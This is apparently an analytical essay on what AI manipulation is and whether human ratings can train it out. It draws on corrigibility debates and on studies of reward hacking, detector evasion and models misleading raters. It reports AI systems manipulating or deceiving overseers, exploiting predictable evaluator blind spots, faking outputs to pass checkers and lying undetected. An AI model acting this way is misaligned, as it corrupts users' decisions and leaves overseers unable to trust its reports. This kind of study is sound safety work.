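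Intent separates a system that reliably acts on such an incentive from one that influences people by accident. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it has anything like a human mind. Systems often try random variations during training, and an adviser that produced one drought opening this way would not have intended anything by it. To establish intent, researchers would usually need to know which outcomes the system predicts and how it ranks them, and this information is not easy to read from a language model.

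Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who is aware of an influence has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't. Janice's case seems to be a problem for this argument, because she didn't welcome the guilt but her father left her free to go to New York. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness only as a proxy for manipulation, one that is good but sometimes counterproductive. Covertness is also awkward to measure, since asking people whether a system influenced them can make them more likely to agree that it did.

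Harm is the hardest to define. On one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. To apply this to the drought report, we have to choose what to compare it with. It harmed the official compared with a plain report if it led her away from the better project, but it may have helped her compared with no report. Carroll and colleagues point out that any choice of baseline involves a value judgment, and that people can disagree about whether some manipulation does harm at all. For instance, making organ donation the default gets more people to register largely because changing a default takes effort.

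### The valet and the photograph albums

*The limits of corrigibility*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a hypothetical case that resembles the water report but has no numbers. An ageing billionaire is about to write his will and asks his valet for the family albums to look through while he decides how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to see every picture, so the valet can skew what he remembers, and therefore what he decides, by putting flattering or unflattering photographs of one grandnephew on top. Armstrong thinks it would be much better to bring a representative selection, and better still to ask the billionaire what he wants to base the decision on and choose pictures accordingly.

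The table applies each account to five cases. The plain report and the crude flattery are those the water adviser might write. The one-sided selection is the drought report. The vivid story is the plain report with the adviser's true account of a care home that had no running water for two days last August. The valet is the one who puts the flattering photographs of a favourite nephew on top.

| Case | Bypasses reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Careless influence | Carroll's four features |
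| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain report | No | No | No | No | Only if the adviser didn't care whether it showed the official her reasons | Perhaps an open intent to convince |
| One-sided selection | On the loose version | Yes, it misdirects her attention | No | Yes, if she doesn't notice | Almost certainly | Incentive and covertness; harm if relining was better; intent unknown |
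| Vivid true story | On the loose version | Only if it causes more alarm than the risk deserves | No | Mostly not | Depends why the adviser included it | Incentive if stories raise ratings; little covertness |
| Crude flattery | On the loose version | Yes, it aims at unearned pride | Hardly any | No, she sees through it | Yes | No incentive with this official, who marks it down |
| Valet | On the loose version | Yes, it skews his memory | No | Yes, if he doesn't notice | Yes | Intent and covertness; incentive if the valet gains; harm if the will isn't what he would have wanted |

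Pressure matters little in these cases, because neither the adviser nor the valet can threaten anyone. It could matter more with an AI companion whose user dreads disappointing it. Under the accounts based on trickery, hidden influence and carelessness, the one-sided selection and the valet's conduct are both manipulation, so we can say that the drought report manipulates the official without choosing among those accounts. They differ on whether flattery that the official notices, or a true story told for effect, is manipulation.

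Armstrong uses the valet to argue that no list of forbidden methods will be enough to prevent manipulation. Some methods are fairly easy to list, such as threatening the billionaire or feeding him slanted information, and an AI could plausibly learn from examples to avoid them. But an AI that could convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable one-hour conversation could comply with the whole list and still lead the billionaire to any decision it chose. Armstrong concludes that we have to judge the outcome, by comparing the person's resulting beliefs and values with some ideal version of what they should have been.

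That standard is hard to apply. Armstrong imagines the billionaire claiming to care only whether his grandnephews are kind, when the valet knows that the billionaire also values flattery and could coax him into admitting it. Should the valet do that, or choose photographs by the criterion he was given? If the billionaire wants to leave his money to charity but has only a vague idea of what makes a charity good, almost anything the valet tells him will shape what he ends up valuing. Christiano, replying to Armstrong, preferred to judge by what the AI is trying to achieve in the conversation.

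### What the manipulated person can rate

These disagreements matter for training because they determine how much manipulation a person can report while it is happening to her. On the view that manipulation is successfully hidden influence, she can't report any of it, because any attempt she notices has failed and so isn't manipulation.

Suppose the adviser writes 100 reports that try to steer the official by bad means. Forty use flattery and guilt, which she notices and rates low. The other 60 arrange the evidence in ways she doesn't notice, and she rates them high. If all 100 reports count as manipulation, she caught 40% of it. If only hidden influence counts, she caught none of the 60 cases, and her low ratings were for something else. The adviser gets the same feedback under either definition, but the definition determines whether that feedback includes any examples of manipulation being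 rated low, or only examples of behaviour that resembles manipulation.

On accounts that allow for open manipulation, the official can notice some manipulation as it happens, depending on the kind of influence. She can recognise pressure while she is under it, as the nagged parent does. She can also recognise some trickery that works on emotions, because people can know that their guilt is excessive and still feel guilty. But she stops holding a belief once she realises it is false, so she can't mark down a trick that relies on a false belief while it is working. The same is often true of misdirected attention. So even if an account allows for open manipulation, the official may still be unable to rate the drought report correctly.

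Training against only successful manipulation may have a further problem, as in Klenk's salesman example. Suppose the developers teach the official to check the units and read the annex first. On the strict hidden view, the adviser has stopped manipulating her, although it writes the same reports as before. If another authority with a less careful official adopts the adviser, it counts as manipulating again. Developers who want the adviser itself to change need a definition that also covers attempts the official sees through.

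Whether influence is hidden also depends on who is looking and when. The official's colleague, reading the drought report with no decision to make, might spot the lump sum immediately, and the official might spot it herself a year later. So even on the hidden view, feedback on real cases is possible if it comes from someone else or after the influence has been discovered.

### Definitions in company documents and EU law

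AI developers and lawmakers have had to define manipulation before philosophers agreed on a definition. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, describes manipulation as trying to influence someone's beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments, and appeal to emotion or self-interest where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It must not use bribery to convince people that something is true, or use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. A separate rule against deception covers false impressions created by technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading framing, so the drought report would also break that rule.

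Anthropic also offers a test based on disclosure. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable sharing, or expects the person to be upset if she found out, that is a red flag for manipulation. The second part is close to a requirement of informed approval. The test works best on influence that depends on secrecy. Janice's father might easily pass the first part, because he is open about what he is doing and thinks Janice ought to feel guilty. Anthropic calls the test a heuristic and asks Claude to draw on its whole understanding of human ethics to decide where the line falls. Claude should use only legitimate means when it tries to influence the beliefs and actions of its overseers, including Anthropic.

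OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told the assistant never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and listed psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of steering. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also lists a platform-wide rule against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's commitments about its own conduct. In products such as ChatGPT, OpenAI promises never to use system messages, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. It also says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. These commitments are relevant to cases like the dam-building company, where the trainer gains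 from the manipulation.

The European Union's AI Act has the most demanding definition. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if the technique meets three conditions. It must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written while the law was a draft, connected "purposefully" with the kind of intent that Carroll and colleagues describe, which doesn't require a system to reason as a human does. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the prohibition can apply to a system even if nobody at the company meant it to manipulate people.

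A person rating AI behaviour usually has little more than the transcript of a conversation. She couldn't use it to apply Article 5(1)(a), because she would need to know what the user would otherwise have decided and how much harm followed. Regulators can investigate such things, but a rater has only a few minutes for each answer. She also couldn't verify OpenAI's commitment about revenue, because it concerns how the company trains its models. She could at least partly check the promise about system messages if the transcript included them.

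A rater can apply only part of Anthropic's disclosure test. She can't see what Claude would be comfortable sharing, but if she notices that an answer is steering the user, she can ask whether the user would be upset to learn how. Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of forbidden methods are the easiest to apply, because a rater can look for bribes, flattery, appeals to irrelevant emotions and lopsided emphasis without knowing why the model used them.

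Even then the rater has to judge the emphasis. Anthropic gives the example of someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it may choose to stress that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. This is selective emphasis too, and a rater has to decide whether it leaves a false impression. With the drought report she has a fair chance, because a careful reader can find the mismatched prices and the annex in the text. If the adviser had left out the history of overruns, the rater would have needed to know about it already to notice the omission.

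## Whether the agent's purpose marks the line

Armstrong's argument leaves developers with two unattractive ways to rule out manipulation. They can forbid a list of methods, which a persuasive enough AI can get around, or they can judge the outcome, which requires knowing what the person ought to believe and value. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong argues that an AI which knew this could pursue the person's values directly, so making it corrigible would add little. He allows that the AI might need only a partial account of those values, such as a range of acceptable outcomes, but thinks it would still have to do almost as much work as a full account would take.

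In the discussion below the post, Christiano and another alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, suggested judging the AI by what it is trying to do.

### Questioning the agent

Christiano imagines an AI that talks to him in order to make him value X. If asked whether he wanted his AI to do this without his knowledge, he would say no, even if the conversation was pleasant. He could also ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it answers that it wants him to believe X, he will tell it that it has misunderstood him and should be conservative about influencing his beliefs in ways he doesn't currently endorse. A corrigible AI will then change its behaviour.

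To carry on, an AI has to lie or ignore the instruction, which Christiano considers a more brazen failure. He can then ask related questions and look for inconsistent answers. To pass enough of these tests, the AI would need an elaborate set of consistent lies. Christiano thinks a series of such tests could show whether an AI is corrigible or is working hard to undermine people's understanding of it, with no unclear cases in between. He suggests this could serve as a definition even if nobody runs the tests in most cases.

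Shah applies the same idea to advice. Suppose the billionaire wants to give his money to charity, and the AI encourages him to focus on administrative costs. If it does so because this would make the charities easier for the AI to evaluate, it has an ulterior motive and isn't corrigible. If it does so because it has noticed that he is very frugal, the advice is fine. Ideally, Shah adds, the AI would list the considerations it expects could convince him and ask which approach he would endorse. Shah concedes that researchers have no good definition of an AI's motivation and no good way to test for bad motivations, but thinks the problem is tractable.

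### True answers that hide a purpose

Armstrong called Christiano's proposal a better version of corrigibility than any he had seen before. But he thought it relied heavily on the AI informing the person successfully, and it is trivial to mislead someone with truthful answers. An AI choosing photographs for the billionaire could truthfully say that it was trying to help him write his will as well as he could.

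Follow-up questions work best against an agent that has to invent things. If each question has a one in ten chance of exposing a contradiction, twenty questions will expose a liar about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). An agent that says only true things has no contradictions to expose. If the water official asks why the overruns are in an annex, the adviser can reply that annexes are the usual place for historical data, and this may well be one of its reasons.

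An agent with several reasons can easily give a partial answer. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She wouldn't donate for any one of these reasons alone, but she can truthfully tell anyone who asks that she wants to help people. The official would need a question that is harder to answer partially, such as "Which effects on me made you write this report and not another?" The official would also have to think to ask it about a report that looked fine to her.

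### Testing for intent without asking

Ward and colleagues define intent without relying on the agent's answers. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent. Someone who waters her plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money may know that the fire will also destroy a neighbour's car. He intends to get the money, but he doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

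In symbols, let π be what the agent does, U its utility and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if there is an alternative π′ for which

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it],

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality. The last condition excludes side effects. (The full definition also limits Y to the circumstances in which the agent meant to bring it about.)

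A water adviser that cares only about its rating expects a 9 for the drought report and a 7 for the plain one. If the official were certain to choose the reservoir whichever report she read, but would still give the plain report a 7, the adviser would still prefer the drought report, so it did not intend her to choose the reservoir. If she were instead certain to feel she had worked everything out for herself, and that feeling is what earned the extra two points, the plain report would also get a 9. The adviser would then have no reason to prefer the drought report, so it did intend the feeling. It leads her to the reservoir as a side effect of pleasing her, so whether it passes a purpose test depends on which effect we ask about. The definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also has trouble with this case, because it requires an objective hidden from the user, and the official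 may know that the adviser wants a high rating.

Ward and colleagues also give a version based only on behaviour, which checks whether the agent acts differently when the outcome is already guaranteed. They told GPT-4, a model from 2023, to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but carried on if the user had mentioned an apple.

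The results of such experiments can be hard to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead not have recognised the instructions until the user named C-4, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. An experimenter who told the water adviser that the official had already chosen the reservoir would face a similar problem. The adviser might write a different report only because an official who has decided needs different information.

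### Habits with no aim behind them

A system can also have a manipulative habit without aiming at what the habit achieves. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in front of the agent, it kept running to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent had not been trying to get the coin, or at least that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for its behavior.

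A water adviser might open with the drought merely because it had picked up dramatic openings in training. It would do so even for an official who had already signed the contract, so the behavioural test would find no intent to influence her choice. The adviser could also answer every question about its purpose honestly. But the opening would mislead an undecided official just as much as if the adviser had intended to influence her.

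In their work on characterising manipulation, Carroll and colleagues describe how this might happen with a recommender system, which chooses what to show people online. A company may repeatedly retrain and adjust the system, keeping whatever is most profitable. This could favour manipulative strategies that raise profits in the long run, even if each version of the system optimises only short-term measures such as clicks and neither the system nor the engineers planned the manipulation.

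Whether to call this manipulation depends partly on how we define the word. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks that someone can manipulate without being aware of intending to, as long as they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they do it. That fits a company seeking profit better than an adviser with no aim. One could also say that the purpose lies in the training, since it produced the dramatic openings because of their effect on raters. But an investigator would have to examine how the developers trained the adviser to discover that kind of purpose, because questioning the adviser or experimenting on it would not reveal it.

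Developers could instead try to remove the incentive from training, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Developers would pick out a "delicate" part of the world that the agent shouldn't use as a means to an end, such as a person's preferences. They would then score each action as if the delicate part were as it would be after some default action. Here, the delicate part could be the official's beliefs and the default could be the plain report. The drought report gets a 9 from an official whose beliefs it has shaped, but perhaps only a 4 if she has the beliefs that the plain report would have given her. The plain report gets a 7 either way, so training now favours it.

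Farquhar and colleagues warn that the agent may still affect the delicate part systematically as a side effect, so their method is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. A person's political beliefs may be fairly robust to accidental influence, but the official's impression of two projects she has just read about is probably less so.

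### The sincere adviser

In Wei Dai's counterexample, an AI has an aim that few people would object to. It tells Christiano that he probably ought to value X, which he currently doesn't, and offers to go through the main arguments for and against. It is completely honest about this. But its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, so it gives some types of argument too much weight and others too little. In trying to make the arguments easy to understand, it also makes them very convincing. Christiano could ask many questions, get an honest answer to each, and still end up convinced of something false. Dai notes that X could also be a factual belief or a strategy.

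On Shah's account, this AI hasn't manipulated anyone, since it has no ulterior motive, and it seems reasonable to call what happened a mistake. Christiano replied that he was hoping only for an AI that tries to help people in the way they want, not one that eliminates the possibility of moral error. Dai wanted an AI at least as competent in philosophy as in science and persuasion, and didn't think that was too much to ask.

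In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes argues that an AI can't successfully explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands it. This is his objection to requiring that the AI have no preference about what the person ends up believing, though he thinks that requirement matches people's intuitions about manipulation well. He wants an AI more like a disagreeable nerd who notices where people are confused and works out how to set them straight. Such an AI is optimising what people believe, and people's beliefs affect what they want.

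So the answer "to get you to believe X" doesn't show that an AI is manipulative, because a good teacher might say the same. It is more useful to ask whether the AI would still want the person to believe X if the evidence pointed the other way. An experimenter could change the engineering studies to favour relining and see whether the adviser changed its recommendation. If it still steered the official towards the reservoir, she would have good reason to distrust it. Dai's adviser would probably pass this test, because its bias affects how it weighs arguments rather than which conclusion it wants.

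Byrnes also doubts that a desire not to manipulate would restrain a very capable AI. People tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't, and those who become good at influencing others usually see this as inspiration or leadership. An AI with some other strong goal could gradually shift people's norms toward that goal while believing that it was giving helpful counsel. It would then give a sincere but wrong answer to Christiano's question.

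### Which version of the user counts

Christiano's test relies on what the user currently endorses, but successful influence can change what the user endorses. Armstrong imagines that the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but denies how senile he is and has a flawed picture of what he used to be like. The valet has to choose whether to serve the billionaire as he is now, as he was, or as he thinks he was.

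Christiano hopes for a "basin of attraction", in which a roughly corrigible AI helps people correct its remaining flaws and so becomes more corrigible. Dai asked whether such an AI should answer to the user as she was before it influenced her or as she is afterwards. Dai argued that the corrections fail if the standard is the original user, because a user whom the AI has convinced of something false will no longer push it back towards her original belief. If the standard is the current user, the corrections may work, but the AI can change that standard by influencing her. Christiano answered that the standard is definitely the current user, and that the AI may influence her values only in the way she wants.

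Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical example in which both standards can go wrong. An AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100, but once converted he scores each further step at +100. If the AI adds up his scores as he gives them, converting him gives the higher total within three steps. If it always uses his initial scores, it leaves him alone, but it would keep showing conspiracy theories forever to a Bob who started out as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either led to undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI could do nothing in many situations. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved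 this problem.

Dai worried that even small errors in an AI's understanding of how users want their values to change could snowball. Users often have only a vague idea of what they want, so the AI's own tendencies would largely determine where they ended up. This matters most when the AI keeps pushing in the same direction. If each of 100 conversations moves a person's views one unit in a random direction, she will typically end up about ten units from where she started. If they all push the same way, she will end up 100 units away. Armstrong hoped that his partial safeguards could, at best, turn an AI's manipulation into a random walk, as in the first case. But a sincere adviser with a consistent bias would push the same way every time without aiming to.

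Christiano agreed that this was a real problem but thought it less urgent than making AI corrigible. He found it plausible that changes in jobs, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries had altered people's values without their endorsement more than AI would. Dai expected AI to have a far greater effect than any other change in communications technology, because it would come to mediate most interactions between people.

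### Measuring influence against doing nothing

The researcher Max Harms tried in 2024 to define manipulation without mentioning purpose at all. His formula compares what happens to a person with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, and amounts to

manipulation = (1 + d)/s − 1.

Here d is the power she loses because of the AI, or zero if she loses none. The term s is how similar her likely values are to those she would otherwise have had, with 1 meaning identical. Harms measures power by how much better things go, by her own values, when she acts on those values than when she acts on values drawn at random. If the drought report would lead any official to choose the reservoir, whatever her values, she has lost her power over the choice, so the report scores above zero.

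Unfortunately, good teaching does too. If conversations about the history of philosophy leave s at 0.8 and take away no power, they score 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. Harms acknowledged this problem when he proposed the formula. Byrnes objected that even straightforwardly true information can change what a person wants, though he later added that this might overstate the problem. The formula also discourages an AI from protecting people against manipulation by others, because without the AI those people would have ended up with different values.

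A year later Harms found a worse flaw in his measure of power. The formula subtracts how good the world would be, averaged over many possible sets of values, when people's actions match their real values. A powerful AI could therefore raise the measured power by making the world terrible whenever people's actions match their values, which they usually do. Harms now recommends keeping the formula only as an example of what can go wrong, although he still thinks corrigibility is a promising target.

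Byrnes considers comparing the person with an idealised version of herself who has had unlimited time to reflect, but he has no idea how to train an AI to care about that. The comparison would also raise Armstrong's problem again, of working out what she ought to value. Even a better formula may not be enough. Carroll and colleagues kept the mathematics of the Bob example and changed only the story, and in some versions the influence seemed desirable. If it was desirable in those versions, the formal structure of a case sometimes lacks the information needed to tell good influence from bad.

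### What knowing the purpose would settle

Knowing an agent's purpose would at least help with Armstrong's objection to lists of forbidden methods. Such lists fail mainly against agents that want a particular result and will look for another way to get it. If the official bans lump-sum prices, an adviser intent on the reservoir will find another way to make relining look expensive. An adviser that just has a habit of quoting lump sums will switch to monthly prices, and the problem may end there. A list could therefore work fairly well for agents that aren't trying to steer anyone, if somebody notices which habits belong on it. Honest mistakes like those of Dai's adviser need a different remedy, because somebody has to understand moral philosophy, or water engineering, well enough to spot them.

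Developers can learn very little about an adviser's purpose from the official's ratings. One adviser might open with droughts to get the reservoir built, another to get a high rating, and a third out of habit. All three could write identical reports, and the official would give each a 9.

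## What ratings teach when they miss some manipulation

The official's ratings affect what the adviser writes next, whatever its reasons for writing a given report. Suppose it flattered her at first and stopped after a year of low ratings for flattery. It may have learned not to manipulate, whether or not she would notice, or it may have learned to refrain only when she would notice. She can't tell which from the end of the flattery alone, but if it has only learned not to get caught, it will keep writing reports like the one on the drought, where she doesn't notice the manipulation.

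### Answering honestly or answering to score well

Christiano drew a similar distinction in 2021, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He imagined training an AI to do some job, such as making money for him, and also to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice wired $1,000 to his bank account. The training would use only questions that people can answer reliably, in the hope that the AI would answer the others honestly too. If it bought a stock because it expected a merger, he would want it to tell him about the merger.

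An AI could do well in this training by translating what it knows into ordinary language. Christiano calls this the intended policy, where a policy is the rule a system follows in choosing what to do. The AI could do equally well by working out which answer will score best, perhaps by predicting what a person would say. Christiano calls this the instrumental policy, because the AI gives good answers only to score well. While people know the right answers, they can't tell the two policies apart by their scores. Once people can't tell good answers from bad ones, an AI following the instrumental policy has no reason to keep giving good ones.

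Christiano saw two reasons why training might favour the instrumental policy. First, the training data may contain predictable errors. Where people are reliably wrong, an AI that gives the answer they expect will outscore one that gives the true answer. Second, an AI whose job already involves predicting people can use the same machinery to predict their answers, but it may have to build new machinery to put its own knowledge into words.

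The water official makes a predictable error of this kind, because she rates arranged evidence above plain reporting. The argument from economy is harder to weigh for a language model, which has learned from human text both to state facts and to predict what people will say. Still, an adviser needs to judge what the official will understand in order to write well for her, and that ability should also help it judge what she will miss.

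Christiano was reasonably optimistic that some approach could deal with both problems, though he expected to run into many more. His impression was that a large share of optimistic machine learning researchers expect smart enough models to report their beliefs honestly, while many alignment researchers are very sceptical.

### When manipulation pays

Take some new invented ratings, on Christiano's scale from 0 to 1, and this time allow for the chance that the official notices. A plain report gets 0.6 on average. A subtly manipulative report gets 0.8 if she misses the manipulation and 0 if she notices it. Call the chance that she notices d. Compared with writing plainly, manipulation gains 0.2 with probability 1 − d and loses 0.6 with probability d, so it pays on average when

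(1 − d) × 0.2 > d × 0.6,

which means when d is below 25%. If she catches a third of the manipulative reports, they average about 0.53 and training favours plain ones. If she catches a fifth, they average 0.64 and training favours manipulation, even though she gives the lowest possible rating every time she spots it.

Developers could extend the scale downwards. If noticed manipulation scores −1, the loss grows to 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 11%. To lower the threshold to 1%, they would need a score of about −19.

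Severe penalties are risky if the official sometimes accuses the adviser unfairly. Suppose she mistakes 5% of plain reports for manipulation. With a penalty score of −1, plain reports now average 0.52 and the threshold goes back up to about 16%. No penalty, however severe, can push the threshold below 5%, because below that rate she would punish plain reports more often than manipulative ones. An adviser facing a very large penalty also does best by writing whatever looks least suspicious, which may not be the most informative report.

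The threshold exists only because missed manipulation scores better than honesty. If both scored 0.6, any chance of detection would give honesty the higher average score (leaving false accusations aside). A human reader may prefer the manipulative report and score it higher, unlike a program that marks answers right or wrong.

### Random misses and predictable ones

So far d has been a single number, but the official probably notices some kinds of manipulation more often than others. What the adviser can learn from her ratings depends on whether she misses any kinds, and on whether it can learn which ones she misses.

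Sometimes training contains no unnoticed manipulation. The developers might use only old decisions that an auditor has already examined in detail, or the adviser might be too unsophisticated to write anything subtle. An adviser that won't manipulate and one that only avoids getting caught then receive the same score on every report. Which one training produces depends on what the system was like beforehand and on which is easier to learn. The ratings can't show which one the developers have, but experiments on whether systems trained to be honest in cases people check are also honest in other cases are relevant.

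In other training, the official misses manipulation at random, perhaps because she is tired on some days. The adviser can't tell which reports she will read closely, so the only way to avoid getting caught is to stop manipulating. Occasional detection can therefore be enough if its rate is above the threshold.

Research on automatic checkers supports this. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of AI systems trained on rewards from checkers that make mistakes. If a checker errs at random, its mistakes multiply the strength of the learning signal by

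1 − (share of wrong answers it accepts) − (share of right answers it rejects).

A checker that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones reduces the training signal to 60% of its full strength, but the signal still favors right answers. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. Another model collapsed when only 30% were flipped, so not every model can tolerate this much error.

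The dangerous case is when the official's blind spots are predictable. Suppose the official catches 90% of reports with mismatched prices but never notices when the adviser buries something in an annex. An adviser that uses each trick half the time gets caught 45% of the time, which is well above the threshold, so manipulation lowers its average score. An adviser that uses only the annex scores 0.8 every time, and raising the penalty doesn't change that because the official never applies it. The adviser can learn to use only the annex without understanding the official, because training strengthens whichever habit scores well.

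In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and predictable errors. They trained language models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker altered to make particular mistakes. Random mistakes mostly slowed training without much changing the final performance. Then they made the checker accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", a model learned to open with it, mostly kept doing the sums properly, and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write what looked like computer code and make up the output. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

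Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the checker had accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because the model learned to produce those answers. But Gupta and Joshi report that when a trigger word worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. That is encouraging for the official, because if somebody read a random share of the annexes, burying things there would be risky again.

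The agent also uses the same parameters for every task, so training reinforces a trick more when it works on many tasks. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that cheating increased when the same checker error worked on more prompts, and that this effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. By the same logic, a framing that sways nearly every official should be easier to learn than one that sways a single official with unusual habits.

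Detection rates can also fall as the adviser improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak system but only 17% from a stronger one. In the water example, a similar fall would take the detection rate below the 25% threshold without anyone changing the ratings or reading less carefully.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes an experiment with almost the same rewards as the worked example: 2 for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it caught. By the same arithmetic, lying gets a higher average reward than telling the truth when the detector catches less than a third of lies. The detector used a language model's internal activity, and Cundy and Gleave could set it to catch anything from about 35% of lies to nearly all of them, though catching more lies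 also meant more false alarms.

The results depended on the training method as well as the detection rate. One method had the model generate its own answers and reinforced those that scored well. Some models trained this way ended up lying in over 85% of their answers without setting off the detector. But the models became honest if the detector was accurate enough, or if the training kept them close enough to an honest starting model. Another method trained the model on a fixed set of answer pairs, so it had little opportunity to discover lies that escaped detection. With this method, the rate of undetected lies stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detection.

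Cundy and Gleave point out that an undetected lie was the highest-scoring answer throughout, so the honest models received less reward than they could have. It is somewhat reassuring that training doesn't always find the best-scoring behaviour. But this depends on the model not exploring very much, and developers usually want it to explore so that it finds better answers.

### Becoming convincing without becoming correct

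*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment with real people. Wen and colleagues trained two models of about seven billion parameters, which was small for the time. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. They then hired people to judge the models' output from before and after training. Thirty-five people judged the story answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for judging correctly.

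Neither model got noticeably better at its task, yet people approved of their output more often. Approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on the stories, depending on which reward model did the training, and by 14 points on the programs. People also became worse at recognising mistakes:

| Task and reward model | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- |
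| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Lack of effort by the judges doesn't explain this, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The model that answered questions about stories had learned to support wrong answers with better-chosen or invented evidence, and to stop contradicting itself halfway through. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models.

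Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the story model usually saw only the opening of each story, which in 86% to 88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it couldn't have recognised a right answer. The story model could therefore learn little except how to sound right.

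Chandna and colleagues then re-ran the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original it had stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. When they cut the stories short again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't come back. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. In the programming task, they found that the model's instructions were cut short about a third of the time, but they didn't repeat that training.

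Wen and colleagues defended the reward model's ignorance as part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. This seems fair up to a point, since the official who never opens the annex is in much the same position as a judge who hasn't read the story. The original result is reasonable evidence about what training does when the overseer can't check and the model can't find the truth. It is poor evidence about how often ordinary training on human ratings makes models misleading, though people usually cited it as that. The re-run gives some reason for hope, because it suggests that when the model could find the right answer and the reward model could recognise it, answering correctly was the easier way to score well.

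### Manipulating only the people it works on

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed products, where the feedback came from users rather than paid raters. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the obvious example. Carroll had studied this danger the year before in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024).

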